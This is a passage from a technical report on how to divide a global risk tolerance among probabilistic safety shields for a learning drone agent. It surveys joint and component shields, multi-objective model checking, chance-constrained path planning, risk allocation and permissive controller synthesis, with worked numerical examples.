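| Vehicle, second task | 60% | Cost | 4,122 | 5,822 |
| Fishery | 75% | Catch | 130.13 | 121.69 |

The flag reduced the cost by 4% and 29% in the two vehicle tasks and increased the fishery catch by 7% (own calculation). In the first task and the fishery, both policies had the required success probability when measured exactly, so the difference comes only from how they behave. The older method found no solution to the fishery problem when it used the union bound as its safety test.

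The second vehicle task also separates two sources of the union-bound method's extra cost. At a required success of only 10%, that method had a cost of 4,113. Measuring the success probability exactly, while still penalizing every unsafe step, reduced the cost to 3,330. Also using the flag reduced it to 1,522. About 70% of the difference (own calculation) therefore came from the repeated penalty, which makes the policy avoid the wrong things.

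The drone would probably gain much less. These tasks tolerated failure on 10% to 90% of runs, and Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues point out that the loss from the union bound disappears as the required probability of safety approaches 1, provided that a probability of 1 is achievable. The experiments also add up risks over time steps for a single safe set. A component shield already avoids that sum, so only the sum over properties remains. The flag adds little computation. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues' method was slightly faster than the older one, because after a violation it follows the lowest-cost policy, which it has already computed.

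### After the first violation

The drawback of that saving in time is that safety no longer affects the policy once the flag is 0. In the first vehicle task, the union-bound policy left the forbidden area as fast as possible after entering it, but the optimal policy continued through it. In the fishery, when the risk of collapse was high, the optimal policy caught whatever was left. The union-bound policy also deliberately gave up on safety, but only in the last steps, when few further penalties could follow.

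Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications. They consider the formulation suitable when a task restarts from the same state after each run and a constraint no longer matters once the run has violated it. A drone that has entered a closed zone should still avoid a crash, so its task doesn't meet the second condition.

A joint shield has the same weakness. After a zone violation, the drone is in the "failed" state, where the minimal violation probability is 1 for every action, so the shield allows all of them, including flying into a wall (own derivation). The global tolerance still holds, and collisions occur on at most 3% of flights. But an agent that benefits from flying without a shield has a reason to violate the least serious property first.

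Component shields don't have this problem. The collision shield ignores the zone, so it keeps blocking dangerous actions after the drone enters it. Its budget of, say, 1.5% covers all flights, including those that have already violated another property.

The designer can combine the two approaches by running the joint shield until the first violation and then switching to component shields for the properties that haven't been violated. This doesn't weaken the joint bound, because a flight that has failed can't add to the joint risk again (own derivation). The component shields may conflict, so the designer should rank the properties, for example by putting collision avoidance first.

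### A separate threshold for each property

The merged state treats a crash and a brief entry into a closed zone as equally bad. An operator may want to limit the risk of a collision to 1.5% and the risk of any violation to 3%. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm for this type of problem. Given several properties φ_i and required probabilities r_i, the algorithm decides whether a single policy can satisfy each φ_i with probability at least r_i, and constructs such a policy if one exists. "No collision" and "no violation" can both be properties in the same query.

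The algorithm first forms a product of the model and the automata, in which each property becomes a set of final states to reach. It then solves a linear programme. The variable y(s, a) stands for the expected number of times that the policy visits state s and chooses action a there. For every state that is not final, departures must balance arrivals:

Σ y(s, a) − Σ P(s′, a′, s) · y(s′, a′) = 1 if s is the starting state, and 0 otherwise.

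The first sum runs over the actions in s, and the second over all states s′ and actions a′ that can lead to s. The expected number of arrivals in a final state equals the probability of ending there, so each requirement becomes one more linear condition. The policy chooses action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y over all actions in s.

These random choices can be necessary. In an example from the paper, one action reaches target 1 with probability 0.6, another reaches target 2 with probability 0.8, and a third reaches each target with probability 0.5. No single action achieves 0.55 for target 1 and 0.25 for target 2, but choosing the first and third actions with equal probability does (own calculation). The programme finds such mixtures, but shields that filter single actions miss them.

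Computing the joint risk exactly takes time polynomial in the size of the model. However, the model must continue after the first violation and record which properties have been violated. This takes one bit per property, so ten properties can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

A designer who hasn't chosen the thresholds yet may want to see every achievable combination of probabilities. The best combinations form the Pareto curve, where no probability can rise unless another falls. Etessami and colleagues show that even with two targets, the number of corners on the curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. It is much faster to compute an approximate curve that contains, for any achievable combination r, a combination t with r ≤ (1 + ε) · t. This takes time polynomial in the model's size and 1/ε.

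The error is relative to the probability of success, so even a small ε can allow an error that is large compared with a risk budget. With ε = 1%, an achievable success probability of 97% may appear as 96.04%, which raises the apparent risk from 3% to 3.96%. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 percentage points requires an ε of about 0.0001 (own calculation).

The result is one policy, but a shield must keep its bounds for every policy it allows. The algorithm by Etessami and colleagues can also check whether all policies in a model meet a combination of thresholds. If a shield filters actions by state, the designer can remove the blocked actions from the model and run this check on the rest.

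### When an opponent is involved

The difference between one joint tolerance and several thresholds becomes much larger when there is an opponent. A joint tolerance still gives a game with one objective. The recursion minimizes the joint risk in the controller's states and maximizes it in the opponent's. It also gives the true worst case when the opponent can trigger only one of several hazards, whereas separate budgets would add up the risks of all of them.

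With separate thresholds and no time limit, an algorithm can approximate the Pareto curve, but no general exact method is known. *Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games* (2019) notes that for three or more targets, it isn't known whether finitely many points determine the curve. *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (2016) gives an exact decision procedure for two total-reward objectives in games that are certain to stop. Winkler and Weininger report from earlier work that the general problem is undecidable if the controller isn't allowed to randomise.

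The drone's 20-step limit makes an exact calculation possible in principle. The designer works backwards, computing a set of achievable thresholds for each state instead of a single number. In a controller's state, the set contains every mixture of points from the successors' sets. In an opponent's state, it contains only the points that all the successors' sets share, and at a random event it contains averages of the successors' points, weighted by probability (own derivation). The sets can gain corners at every step, so the calculation may still become too large.

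*Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) studies requirements without numerical thresholds. Each requirement is that the run reaches a target, or never leaves a safe set, either with probability 1 or with a probability above 0. Deciding whether the controller can meet all the requirements together is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory but probably more than polynomial time. Even in an MDP, where there is no opponent, the problem is PSPACE-hard when the controller must reach several targets with probability 1.

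If several safety properties must all hold with probability 1, they can be merged into the single property of staying in the intersection of the safe sets. This works only when the required probability is 1, because two properties that each hold with probability 0.98 may both hold with a probability of only 0.96.

Mixing "and" and "or" in the requirements makes the problem harder. In an example by Graf and colleagues, the controller moves to s1 or s2, and from s1 the opponent moves to s3 or s4. The controller wins if the run reaches s3 with certainty, or if s2 and s4 both have a positive probability. If the controller always chooses s1, the opponent can win by sometimes choosing s4. If the controller sometimes chooses s2, the opponent can win by always choosing s3. Whichever player commits to a strategy first loses. Deciding whether the controller can win such games is NEXPTIME-hard, so no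 polynomial-time algorithm exists. If the requirements include staying in a safe set with positive probability, it isn't known whether any algorithm can decide this.

### Joint shields for groups of properties

If the full joint model is too large, the designer can compute the joint risk within groups of properties and use the union bound between the groups. Each group has one shield and one budget, and the budgets must add up to at most the global tolerance. The additive theorem applies as before, with groups in place of single properties. For the ten components of 100 states, small groups remain cheap (own calculation):

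| Grouping | States in total |
|---|---|
| Ten single components | 1,000 |
| Five pairs | 50,000 |
| Two groups of five | 2 × 10^10 |
| One group of ten | 10^20 |

For a fixed policy, the best pair of properties to merge is the pair most often violated together. In the earlier example with single risks of 2%, 0.5% and 0.5%, the collision and zone violations both occur on 0.3% of flights, so merging these two properties lowers the bound from 3% to 2.7%.

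For shields, it may be better to combine a different pair of properties, because the budgets must cover the worst policy the shields allow. If the shields always allow both of the drone's routes, the combined collision and battery risk is at most 2.1% around the buildings and 2.35% through the gap. A joint shield for these two properties therefore needs a budget of 2.35%, compared with a total of 2.85% for two separate shields. Adding 0.1% for the zone gives 2.45%, the same as for a single shield over all three properties. Merging the zone with either of the other properties would save nothing here (own calculation).

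Whether grouping is worthwhile also depends on how much of the state the properties share. Suppose the drone's model has 1,000 positions, 50 arrangements of other aircraft, 20 charge levels and 2 zone settings. A joint collision and battery shield needs a million states, and a shield for all three properties needs two million. With five actions and 20 steps, the full recursion computes 200 million action values, which an ordinary computer can manage, so the designer might as well merge all three properties for this recursion (own example). A history-based joint shield is more demanding. Heck and colleagues point out that constructing a permissive one can require a large set of histories and actions.

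The shields of separate groups can still block each other's actions, so properties that often conflict belong in the same group. With budgets of 1.6% for collisions and 0.7% for the battery, the only option that both of the drone's shields allowed was to choose randomly between the routes. A single shield with the combined budget of 2.3% can allow the route around the buildings on every flight.

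## How does chance-constrained planning divide a risk tolerance?

If the drone has several shields, the designer still has to choose their budgets. Engineers who plan paths for vehicles solve a similar problem. A chance-constrained planner looks for the path that minimizes a quantity such as fuel use while keeping the probability of breaking at least one constraint within a tolerance. Like the designer of the shields, it divides the tolerance into budgets and relies on the union bound. It usually has many more budgets to choose, because every constraint gets one at every time step.

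### From one joint constraint to many single ones

Ono and colleagues describe the vehicle's motion by

x(t + 1) = A · x(t) + B · u(t) + w(t).

Here, x is the state (position and velocity), u is the control input, and w is a normally distributed disturbance such as a gust. The matrices A and B describe how the vehicle moves. A condition such as "stay south of the wall" has the form h_i · x ≤ g_i, where h_i gives the wall's direction, g_i gives its position, and x is the state at the time to which condition i applies. If there are N conditions along the path and the tolerance is Δ, the joint chance constraint is

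P(h_i · x ≤ g_i for every i) ≥ 1 − Δ.

Checking this directly requires an integral over many dimensions, for which there is no closed formula. The planner therefore replaces the joint constraint with N single ones:

P(h_i · x > g_i) ≤ δ_i for every i, with δ_1 + … + δ_N ≤ Δ.

By the union bound, any plan that meets the single constraints also meets the joint one. Each single constraint is easy to check because it involves only one normally distributed number, h_i · x.

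The simplest choice is to give every condition the same budget, Δ/N. Blackmore and colleagues and Nemirovski and Shapiro both did this in 2006, according to Ono and colleagues. But equal budgets don't depend on where the vehicle can benefit from risk. In 2008, Ono and Williams proposed that the planner choose the budgets together with the path.

Their example is a racing car that has to reach the finish as fast as possible with a crash probability below 0.1%. To allow for errors, the driver plans a path that keeps a margin from the walls. If the margin is the same width everywhere, the car takes the corner wide and loses time. A good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner, where it shortens the path, and a wide one along the straight, where driving close to the wall saves no time. Both plans can have the same total risk, but the second is faster.

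### The safety margin as a function of the budget

A budget determines how far the planned path must stay from a wall. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of h_i · x, and let x̄ be the planned state. Then h_i · x is normally distributed around h_i · x̄, and the probability that it exceeds g_i is at most δ_i exactly when

h_i · x̄ ≤ g_i − m_i(δ_i), where m_i(δ_i) = σ_i · z(δ_i).

Here z(δ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. The probabilistic constraint thus becomes an ordinary constraint on the planned path, with the wall moved inwards by the margin m_i.

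| Budget | Margin in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 |
| 1% | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 |

The margin grows slowly as the budget shrinks. Cutting a budget from 1% to 0.1% widens the margin by only a third (own calculation).

The standard deviations depend on how the vehicle corrects its errors. Ono and colleagues use the rule

u = ū + K · (x − x̄),

where ū is the planned input and the matrix K sets how strongly the vehicle steers back towards the plan. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the state and W that of the disturbance, the covariance one step later is

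(A + B · K) · Σ · (A + B · K)ᵀ + W.

Neither the planned path nor the budgets appear in this formula, so the planner can calculate every σ_i in advance.

The formula fails if a large error requires more thrust or steering than the vehicle has, because the state is then no longer normally distributed. Ono and colleagues count this as another kind of failure and give it its own risk budgets, with the sum of all budgets at most Δ. The vehicle then has a probability of at least 1 − Δ of meeting its constraints without ever reaching the limits of its controls. On those runs, it behaves like a vehicle without such limits, so calculating the risk with a normal distribution is valid.

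### Why small budgets make the problem convex

An optimisation problem is convex if its cost function is convex and any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted. If no small change improves a solution to such a problem, that solution is the best one overall.

Here, the cost function is convex by assumption, so the only difficulty is the margin. Let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution. Differentiating the margin gives

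m′(δ) = −σ / φ(z(δ)) and m″(δ) = σ · z(δ) / φ(z(δ))² (own derivation).

The second derivative is positive when z(δ) is positive, which is true for budgets below 50%. Ono and colleagues therefore assume a tolerance of at most 50%, which is hardly a restriction in practice. Standard software can then find the best path and the best budgets in one calculation.

### Where the last unit of risk should go

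Suppose that the cost rises by c_i for every unit by which margin i widens. A little more budget for constraint i narrows its margin and saves

c_i · σ_i / φ(z(δ_i))

per unit of risk. If this saving is larger for one constraint than for another, moving a little risk to the first lowers the total cost. At the optimum, the saving must therefore be the same for every constraint that affects the cost (own derivation). The common value acts as a price for risk, which can also help to divide a tolerance among several agents.

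For example, let two margins have cost weights of 4 and 1, a standard deviation of 1 each, and a total budget of 2%. Equal division gives each constraint 1%, and the cost is

4 × 2.3263 + 2.3263 ≈ 11.63.

At this point, one more unit of risk saves four times as much at the first margin as at the second. Moving risk to the first margin narrows this difference until it disappears at budgets of about 1.66% and 0.34%. The cost is then

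4 × 2.1303 + 2.7039 ≈ 11.23 (own calculation).

The first constraint now has almost five times the budget of the second, yet the cost has fallen by only 3.5%. Even if each constraint had the full 2%, which would exceed the tolerance, the cost would be 10.27. Therefore, no division of the 2% can reduce the cost by more than about 12% compared with equal division.

The potential gain is larger with many constraints. If a planner divides 2% equally among 40 constraints, each has a budget of 0.05% and a margin of 3.29 standard deviations. If only one constraint affects the planner's objective and the path has almost no risk of violating the others, the planner can give that one nearly the whole 2%. This reduces its margin by 38%, to about 2.05 standard deviations (own calculation).

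### Iterative risk allocation

A planner can also improve the budgets step by step. In iterative risk allocation, which Ono and Williams introduced in 2008, it alternates between finding a path for fixed budgets and adjusting the budgets to that path. A simple version works as follows (own formulation):

1. Give every constraint the same budget and find the cheapest path.
2. Calculate the risk that this path actually incurs at each constraint. A constraint binds if the path runs along the edge of its margin, so that it uses its whole budget.
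3. Lower the budget of every constraint that doesn't bind, for example to halfway between its old budget and the risk incurred.
4. Divide the freed risk equally among the constraints that bind.
5. Find the cheapest path for the new budgets and return to step 2. Stop when the cost hardly falls any more, or when either all the constraints bind or none does.

The cost can't rise from one round to the next, because the old path still satisfies all the new constraints. The budgets in step 3 stay above the risk incurred, and those in step 4 only increase.

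Suppose the drone passes walls at four points, its position has a standard deviation of one metre at each, and the total budget is 2%. Each point starts with 0.5%, which requires a margin of 2.58 metres. At one point, a corner, the path runs along the edge of this margin. At the other three, it stays 3.5 metres from the wall, where the risk is only 0.023%. If these three distances don't change, the rounds proceed as follows (own calculation):

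| Round | Budget at each of the three other points | Budget at the corner | Margin at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50% | 0.50% | 2.58 m |
| 1 | 0.26% | 1.22% | 2.25 m |
| 2 | 0.14% | 1.57% | 2.15 m |
| Limit | 0.02% | 1.93% | 2.07 m |

Most of the benefit comes in the first round. However, this procedure only moves risk away from constraints that don't bind. In the example with weights of 4 and 1, both constraints bind under equal division, so the procedure stops immediately with a cost of 11.63. Optimising the path and the budgets together finds the solution with a cost of 11.23.

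### Obstacles and either-or constraints

So far, every condition had to hold, but to avoid an obstacle such as a rectangular building, the drone only has to be north, south, east or west of it. The permitted area is no longer convex, because a straight line between two safe positions may pass through the building.

Ono and colleagues choose one side of the building for each time step and require the drone to be on that side with a probability of at least 1 − δ_i. They call this risk selection. It is safe because a drone north of the building is outside it. It is also slightly too strict, because a drone pushed south of the northern edge by a gust may still be clear of the building to the east.

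Once the planner has chosen a side for every step, the problem is convex again. But with ten time steps and one rectangle, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 ways to choose. The planner uses a method called branch and bound to avoid trying them all:

1. It starts without any obstacle constraints.
2. It chooses a side for one time step, then for another, and so on. Each choice creates a new branch of a search tree.
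3. At each branch, it calculates a lower bound on the cost by ignoring the obstacle at all the steps for which it hasn't chosen a side yet.
4. If this lower bound is above the cost of the best complete path found so far, it discards the whole branch.
5. When every step has a side, it optimises the path and budgets exactly and keeps the result if it is the cheapest so far.

The planner has to calculate many lower bounds, so Ono and colleagues simplify the calculation by giving every constraint the full tolerance Δ. The margins are then fixed numbers, and with a linear cost function the problem becomes a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. The resulting path is usually not allowed, because its budgets add up to far more than Δ. But its margins are never wider than those of a permitted path, so its cost is a valid lower bound.

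The complete planner, p-Sulu, also chooses when the vehicle reaches each of its goals. In one example, a vehicle has to pass through area A, avoid an obstacle, and reach area B. The time limits allow it to be in A at step 1, 2 or 3. The planner finds no path that reaches A at step 1. If the vehicle is in A at step 2, it can reach B at step 4 for a cost of 10 or at step 5 for a cost of 8. If it is in A at step 3, the lower bound on the cost is 9, which is above 8, so the planner discards this option without working out the rest of the path.

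A user can give p-Sulu several groups of goals, each with its own tolerance. The planner divides each tolerance within its group but doesn't move risk between groups. If every safety property has its own group, the user still has to decide how to divide the risk tolerance among the properties, which is what the designer of the drone's shields is trying to work out.

### How much optimised budgets saved

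Ono and colleagues used 100 simple tasks to test the part of the planner that handles obstacles. In each task, a vehicle had to cross a unit square from corner to corner in ten steps, avoiding a randomly placed square obstacle. The risk tolerance was 1%. They compared optimised budgets with equal ones and with particle control, which plans on a sample of possible disturbances and allows the plan to fail on only a small share of them. They measured each plan's failure rate in a million simulations. The table shows averages.

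| Method | Computation time | Failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised budgets, with error correction | 54.8 s | 0.96% | 0.666 |
| Optimised budgets, without error correction | 25.0 s | 0.95% | 0.672 |
| Equal budgets | 0.42 s | 0.022% | 0.726 |
| Particle control, 100 samples | 41.7 s | 12.4% | 0.635 |

The plans with optimised budgets used almost the whole tolerance, and they had lower costs than those with equal budgets in all 100 tasks. The average reduction was only 7% to 8%, although the optimised plans failed more than 40 times as often (own calculation). As in the example with two margins, a large change in risk produced only a small change in cost.

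The better budgets also took much longer to compute. Ono and colleagues write that optimising them doubles the computation time, but they measured increases by a factor of 60 to 130. Particle control had the lowest cost only because it exceeded the risk tolerance. More samples would make it more accurate, but with 300 samples one task took 4,596 seconds, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory.

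Instead of using budgets, a planner could add a penalty to its objective whenever the vehicle is inside the obstacle. Ono and colleagues tried this in a simplified version of the task. With a penalty of 1, the vehicle always went straight through the obstacle. With a penalty of 10, the failure rate ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on where the obstacle was. With a penalty of 100, it ranged from 0.9% to 12%. A fixed penalty therefore doesn't keep the risk within a given tolerance, and the designer would have to adjust it for each task.

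The complete p-Sulu planner stayed within its risk tolerances in larger tasks. The table compares it with Sulu, an earlier planner that ignores uncertainty, and includes one of three similar air taxi flights.

| Task and requirement | Tolerance | Failures with p-Sulu | Failures with Sulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two waypoints: avoid obstacles | 10% | 9.5% | 94% |
| Two waypoints: avoid obstacles | 0.1% | 0.096% | 94% |
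| Air taxi: use the right runways | 10% | 9.1% | 99.9% |
| Air taxi: fly over a scenic area | 10% | 8.5% | 81% |
| Air taxi: avoid no-fly zones | 0.01% | 0.0027% | 37% |
| Cargo spacecraft: stay within sensor range | 0.5% | 0.24% | 92% |
| Cargo spacecraft: reach every goal | 0.5% | 0.29% | 100% |

Sulu fails so often because the lowest-cost path usually touches the edge of an obstacle or a target area, where any disturbance can push the vehicle into the obstacle or out of the target area. Keeping a margin raised the cost of the air taxi's three flights by 11% to 14% (own calculation from the paper's figures). For the spacecraft, a Japanese supply vehicle approaching the International Space Station, the increase was only 0.2%. Compared with a conventional approach path, which almost never failed, p-Sulu saved about 12 kilograms of fuel.

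The savings can be much larger when a larger risk budget makes a new route available. In an indoor task, a vehicle could reach its goal through a narrow passage or by a detour around an obstacle. With a tolerance of 10%, the planner chose the passage, at a cost of 1.21. Reducing the tolerance to 1% made it choose the detour, which tripled the cost to 3.64. Reducing it further to 0.1% widened the margins and raised the cost by only about 5%, to 3.84. The drone faces the same situation with the gap between the buildings.

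The planner checks the vehicle's position only at each time step, and one of the planned paths appears to cut across an obstacle between steps. Planning the air taxi's flights took between one and six and a half minutes of computation, and the time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles. Ono and colleagues therefore see p-Sulu as a tool for planning before take-off.

### Choosing the budgets while the vehicle moves

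At every time step of the journey, a model predictive controller plans a few steps ahead from the vehicle's current position and carries out only the first step. It can choose new budgets each time it plans. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, argue that fixed budgets are too cautious here because they stay the same whether a forbidden area is close to the vehicle or far away.

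They also let the controller choose how strongly the vehicle corrects its errors. Stronger correction reduces the standard deviations and so narrows the margins, but it takes more control effort. The margin is now a product of two quantities the controller chooses, the standard deviation and z(δ), so the problem is no longer convex. Earlier methods, including that of Ono and Williams, optimise the budgets and the correction rule in turn, holding one fixed while changing the other. Barbosa and Löfberg point out that this is not guaranteed to reach even a local optimum.

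Their controller instead selects one of 125 correction rules that they calculate in advance. For each rule, the standard deviations are fixed numbers. A branch-and-bound search chooses the rule and the budgets together, without having to solve 125 separate problems. To make the calculation fast, Barbosa and Löfberg replace the function z with simpler approximations that never make the margins too narrow. They test three versions of the method on a vehicle that plans ten steps ahead:

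| Average time to compute a plan | Three new versions | Trying all 125 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Without an obstacle | 0.31 to 0.73 s | 1.40 s |
| With one obstacle | 0.35 to 9.2 s | 224 s |

With an obstacle, the fastest version is about 650 times as fast as trying every rule (own calculation). The vehicle model advances in steps of 0.1. If the unit is seconds, even this version is too slow to plan at every step. The times come from a single run in each setting.

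The controller's cost function penalizes total risk as well as control effort. When Barbosa and Löfberg raised the weight of the risk penalty from 1 to 10, the vehicle took a longer path that kept farther from the obstacle. They don't report failure rates or a comparison with equal risk budgets, so it isn't clear how much choosing the budgets online helps.

Their 15% tolerance applies only to leaving the permitted area or entering the forbidden one. Missing the target and exceeding the control limits have separate, fixed tolerances of 1% per constraint. Each new plan may use the full 15% again, so the 15% limits the predicted risk of one plan, not of the whole journey.

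### What the planner knows and a shield doesn't

All these methods calculate the margin from a known distribution. If a designer knows only the mean and variance of the disturbance, Cantelli's inequality gives a margin that is valid for every distribution with that mean and variance. For a budget of 1%, this margin is 9.95 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution (own calculation). Barbosa and Löfberg consider the inequality far too cautious when the disturbance really is normally distributed. A shield built on a Markov decision process does not assume a normal distribution, but it requires the transition probabilities.

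A planner also calculates each risk for one planned path and one correction rule, whereas a shield has to cover every policy it allows. In the example with four walls, three points got budgets of 0.023% because the path stayed 3.5 metres away from them. A shield with the same budgets would have to keep every agent about 3.5 metres from these walls, including an agent with a good reason to fly closer. A small budget can therefore restrict a shielded agent even where it would not affect a planner, because the planner's path already carries little risk there.

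This difference remains even for a supervisor that works much like a shield. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2020) adds such a supervisor to an existing flight controller. When a command would make a violation too likely, the supervisor replaces it with a permitted one, staying close to the original where it can. It uses the same margin formula, but it doesn't need information about the purpose of the flight. However, unlike a learning agent, the flight controller follows a fixed, linear rule, so the supervisor can predict the distribution of the aircraft's state at every later step if the command stays the same.

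Finally, a planner has a cost function. The rule that the last unit of risk must reduce the cost by the same amount everywhere only makes sense if the designer can say how much a narrower margin reduces it, which for a vehicle may be measured in fuel or time. The designer of a shield often doesn't know what the agent will be trained to do. Even if the designer knows the reward, the value of allowing the collision shield an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk depends on how the agent would act under the looser limit, and the agent may not have learned that yet.

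## How should the tolerance be divided so that shields block fewer actions?

Without a planner's cost function, the designer of the drone's shields needs another way to compare budgets. One measure is permissiveness, such as the share of an agent's proposals that the shields allow. Another is the expected reward of an agent that learns behind the shields. Let G(e_1, …, e_n) be the chosen measure for n component shields with budgets e_1 to e_n. The designer's problem is then (own formulation):

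maximise G(e_1, …, e_n)

subject to e_1 + … + e_n ≤ Δ and e_i ≥ V_i for every i.

Here, Δ is the global tolerance and V_i is the minimal violation probability of property i at the start.

These conditions don't ensure that a single policy can satisfy all the shields, because each V_i may require a different policy. In the earlier example with two actions, both minima were zero, but every run broke one of the properties. The designer can avoid such conflicts by using a common fallback policy f and replacing each V_i with F_i, the probability that f breaks property i. If the drone's fallback is the route around the buildings, 0.8 percentage points of the tolerance remain to distribute. The remainder depends on the fallback, so the designer may want to solve the problem for several fallbacks and keep the best result.

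One allocation can be more permissive while another earns more reward. For example, allowing ten harmless ways of circling above the depot adds more actions than allowing one passage that shortens the flight. Expected reward is closer to what the operator wants, but measuring it may require training a new agent for every allocation.

### Permissiveness rises in steps

A finite model has only finitely many shields that either allow or block each action, so a shield's permissiveness rises in steps as its budget grows. An action becomes available once the budget covers the worst-case risk of a shield that allows it. Extra budget that doesn't reach the next step has no effect.

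Suppose the tolerance is 3%. Shield A stops blocking one action when its total budget reaches 0.5% and a second at 2.4%, while shield B stops blocking one at 0.4% and a second at 1.8%. Each total includes the risk of the actions the shield already allows (own example).

| Budget of A | Budget of B | Actions unlocked | Idle part of the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 2 | 2.1% |
| 2.4% | 0.4% | 3 | 0.2% |
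| 0.5% | 1.8% | 3 | 0.7% |

Dividing the tolerance equally leaves most of it unused. The other two divisions each allow three actions, and which is better depends on whether A's second action or B's is more useful. Allowing all four actions would require a tolerance of 4.2%.

Small adjustments don't lead from the first row to either of the others. If the designer moves 0.2 points from B to A, the shields still allow the same actions. Iterative risk allocation would stop immediately because neither shield uses its whole budget. The planner's rule that the last unit of risk should save the same amount everywhere doesn't help either, because the saving is zero almost everywhere.

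Randomisation can smooth out the steps. With a collision budget of 1.5%, for example, the drone's shield can allow the gap with a probability of up to 40%. Each small increase in the budget then raises the permitted probability slightly. The operator has to accept that the shield will sometimes block an action that it allowed in the same situation on another flight.

### When both shields block the same action

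The table above counts each shield's gains separately, which works only if no two shields block the same action. Suppose there is also an action c, which A allows only if its budget is at least 1.2% and B allows only if its budget is at least 1.3%. With budgets of 0.5% for A and 0.4% for B, both shields block c. Raising only A's budget to 1.2% unlocks no actions, and neither does raising only B's to 1.3%, but raising both unlocks c.

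| Budget of A | Budget of B | Other actions | Action c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 2 | Allowed | 3 |
| 2.4% | 0.4% | 3 | Blocked | 3 |
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 3 | Blocked | 3 |
| 1.2% | 1.8% | 3 | Allowed | 4 |

The best division is now 1.2% and 1.8%. Without c, it would be no better than the third row of the table.

In the corridor model of Heck and colleagues, the offline shield allowed 2.0% of the greedy agent's choices at a threshold of 0.05, 20.2% at 0.1 and 96.8% at 0.2. Suppose a system has two properties, each with a shield that follows this pattern, and a total tolerance of 0.2. If each shield checks a different half of the agent's decisions, equal budgets allow 20.2% of them, while giving the whole tolerance to one shield allows 49.4%, the average of 96.8% and 2.0%. If both shields check every decision, equal budgets can allow up to 20.2%, while giving the whole tolerance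 to one shield allows at most 2.0%, because the other shield blocks the rest (own calculation).

The value of a budget also depends on the agent. In the small drone model, Heck and colleagues found the following shares of allowed choices with the offline shield:

| Agent | Classical shield | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 55.4% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
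| Greedy | 20.7% | 21.8% | 25.9% | 65.6% |

For the timid agent, the first percentage point of risk provides almost all the benefit, so the designer could give the rest of the tolerance to other properties. The same division would barely help the greedy agent. The designer should therefore measure permissiveness on logs from the agent that will run with the shields, and repeat the measurement if the agent changes. The measurement needs a moderate amount of data. In most of the experiments, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps, although the greedy agent in the small drone model needed more.

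### Choosing the allowed actions with an integer program

The designer may also have to choose a shield for each budget, because one budget can support several saturated shields, none of which is more permissive than all the others. Permissive controller synthesis, which Dräger and colleagues developed for stochastic games, finds the set of allowed actions with the lowest penalty for blocking.

The method computes a multi-strategy, which assigns a set of allowed actions to each of the controller's states. The multi-strategy can serve as a component shield if every way of choosing among the allowed actions gives a sound strategy.

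The penalties can be static or dynamic. Static penalties add up over all the states where the multi-strategy blocks an action. Dynamic penalties also account for how often the agent would reach those states, by using the highest expected total over a run. If the drone almost never flies down a certain street, blocking a turn there adds little to the dynamic penalty but adds its full amount to the static one.

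With a limit on risk, the search for the best multi-strategy with static penalties can be written as follows (own adaptation). The variable y(s, a) is 1 if the shield allows action a in state s and 0 if it blocks a. The variable x(s), between 0 and 1, is an upper bound on the violation probability from s, and ψ(s, a) is the penalty for blocking a in s.

minimise Σ ψ(s, a) · (1 − y(s, a)) over the controller's states and actions

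subject to:

- x(s_0) ≤ e, where s_0 is the starting state and e is the budget;
- Σ y(s, a) ≥ 1 in each of the controller's states, so that at least one action remains;
- x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) − (1 − y(s, a)) for each of the controller's actions;
- x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for each of the opponent's actions;
- x(s) = 1 in every bad state.

If the shield allows an action, the third condition makes x(s) at least the risk of taking it. If the shield blocks the action, the right-hand side is zero or less, so the condition has no effect. For the drone, the state also has to include the number of steps left. The original program of Dräger and colleagues is for a reward that must reach a minimum, so it needs extra variables to rule out endless loops without any reward. An upper limit on risk doesn't require those variables (own derivation).

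Finding the optimal multi-strategy is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case. Dräger and colleagues prove the NP-hardness using the knapsack problem, where someone has to pack items worth at least a given amount without exceeding a weight limit. In their construction, packing an item corresponds to blocking an action. The item's weight is the penalty, and its value is the reward that the controller secures by blocking it.

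Standard solvers can still handle many practical cases. The table compares the time to compute a single strategy with the time to compute an optimal deterministic multi-strategy, using the faster of the two solvers tested and both of the paper's optimisations.

| Model | States | Single strategy | Multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying cloud services | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.7 s |
| Choosing data sources for a phone app | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.6 s |
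| Investing in a hostile market | 21,593 | 2.2 s | 209 s |
| Managing demand in a local electricity grid | 62,245 | 5.6 s | 19.4 s |
| Forming teams of agents | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.8 s |

The largest model was the fastest to solve, so the number of states alone is a poor predictor of solving time. The number of actions in the controller's states also affects it, because each action needs an integer variable. The solver produces a series of sound, increasingly permissive solutions, so the designer can stop early and use the best one so far.

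In the electricity grid example, the multi-strategy had to limit the probability that a user deviates from a protocol for spreading demand. When Dräger and colleagues lowered the limit from 10% to 1%, the optimal penalty rose from 52 to 186. With a few more such pairs of limit and penalty for each property, a designer could see which property would benefit most from the next part of the tolerance.

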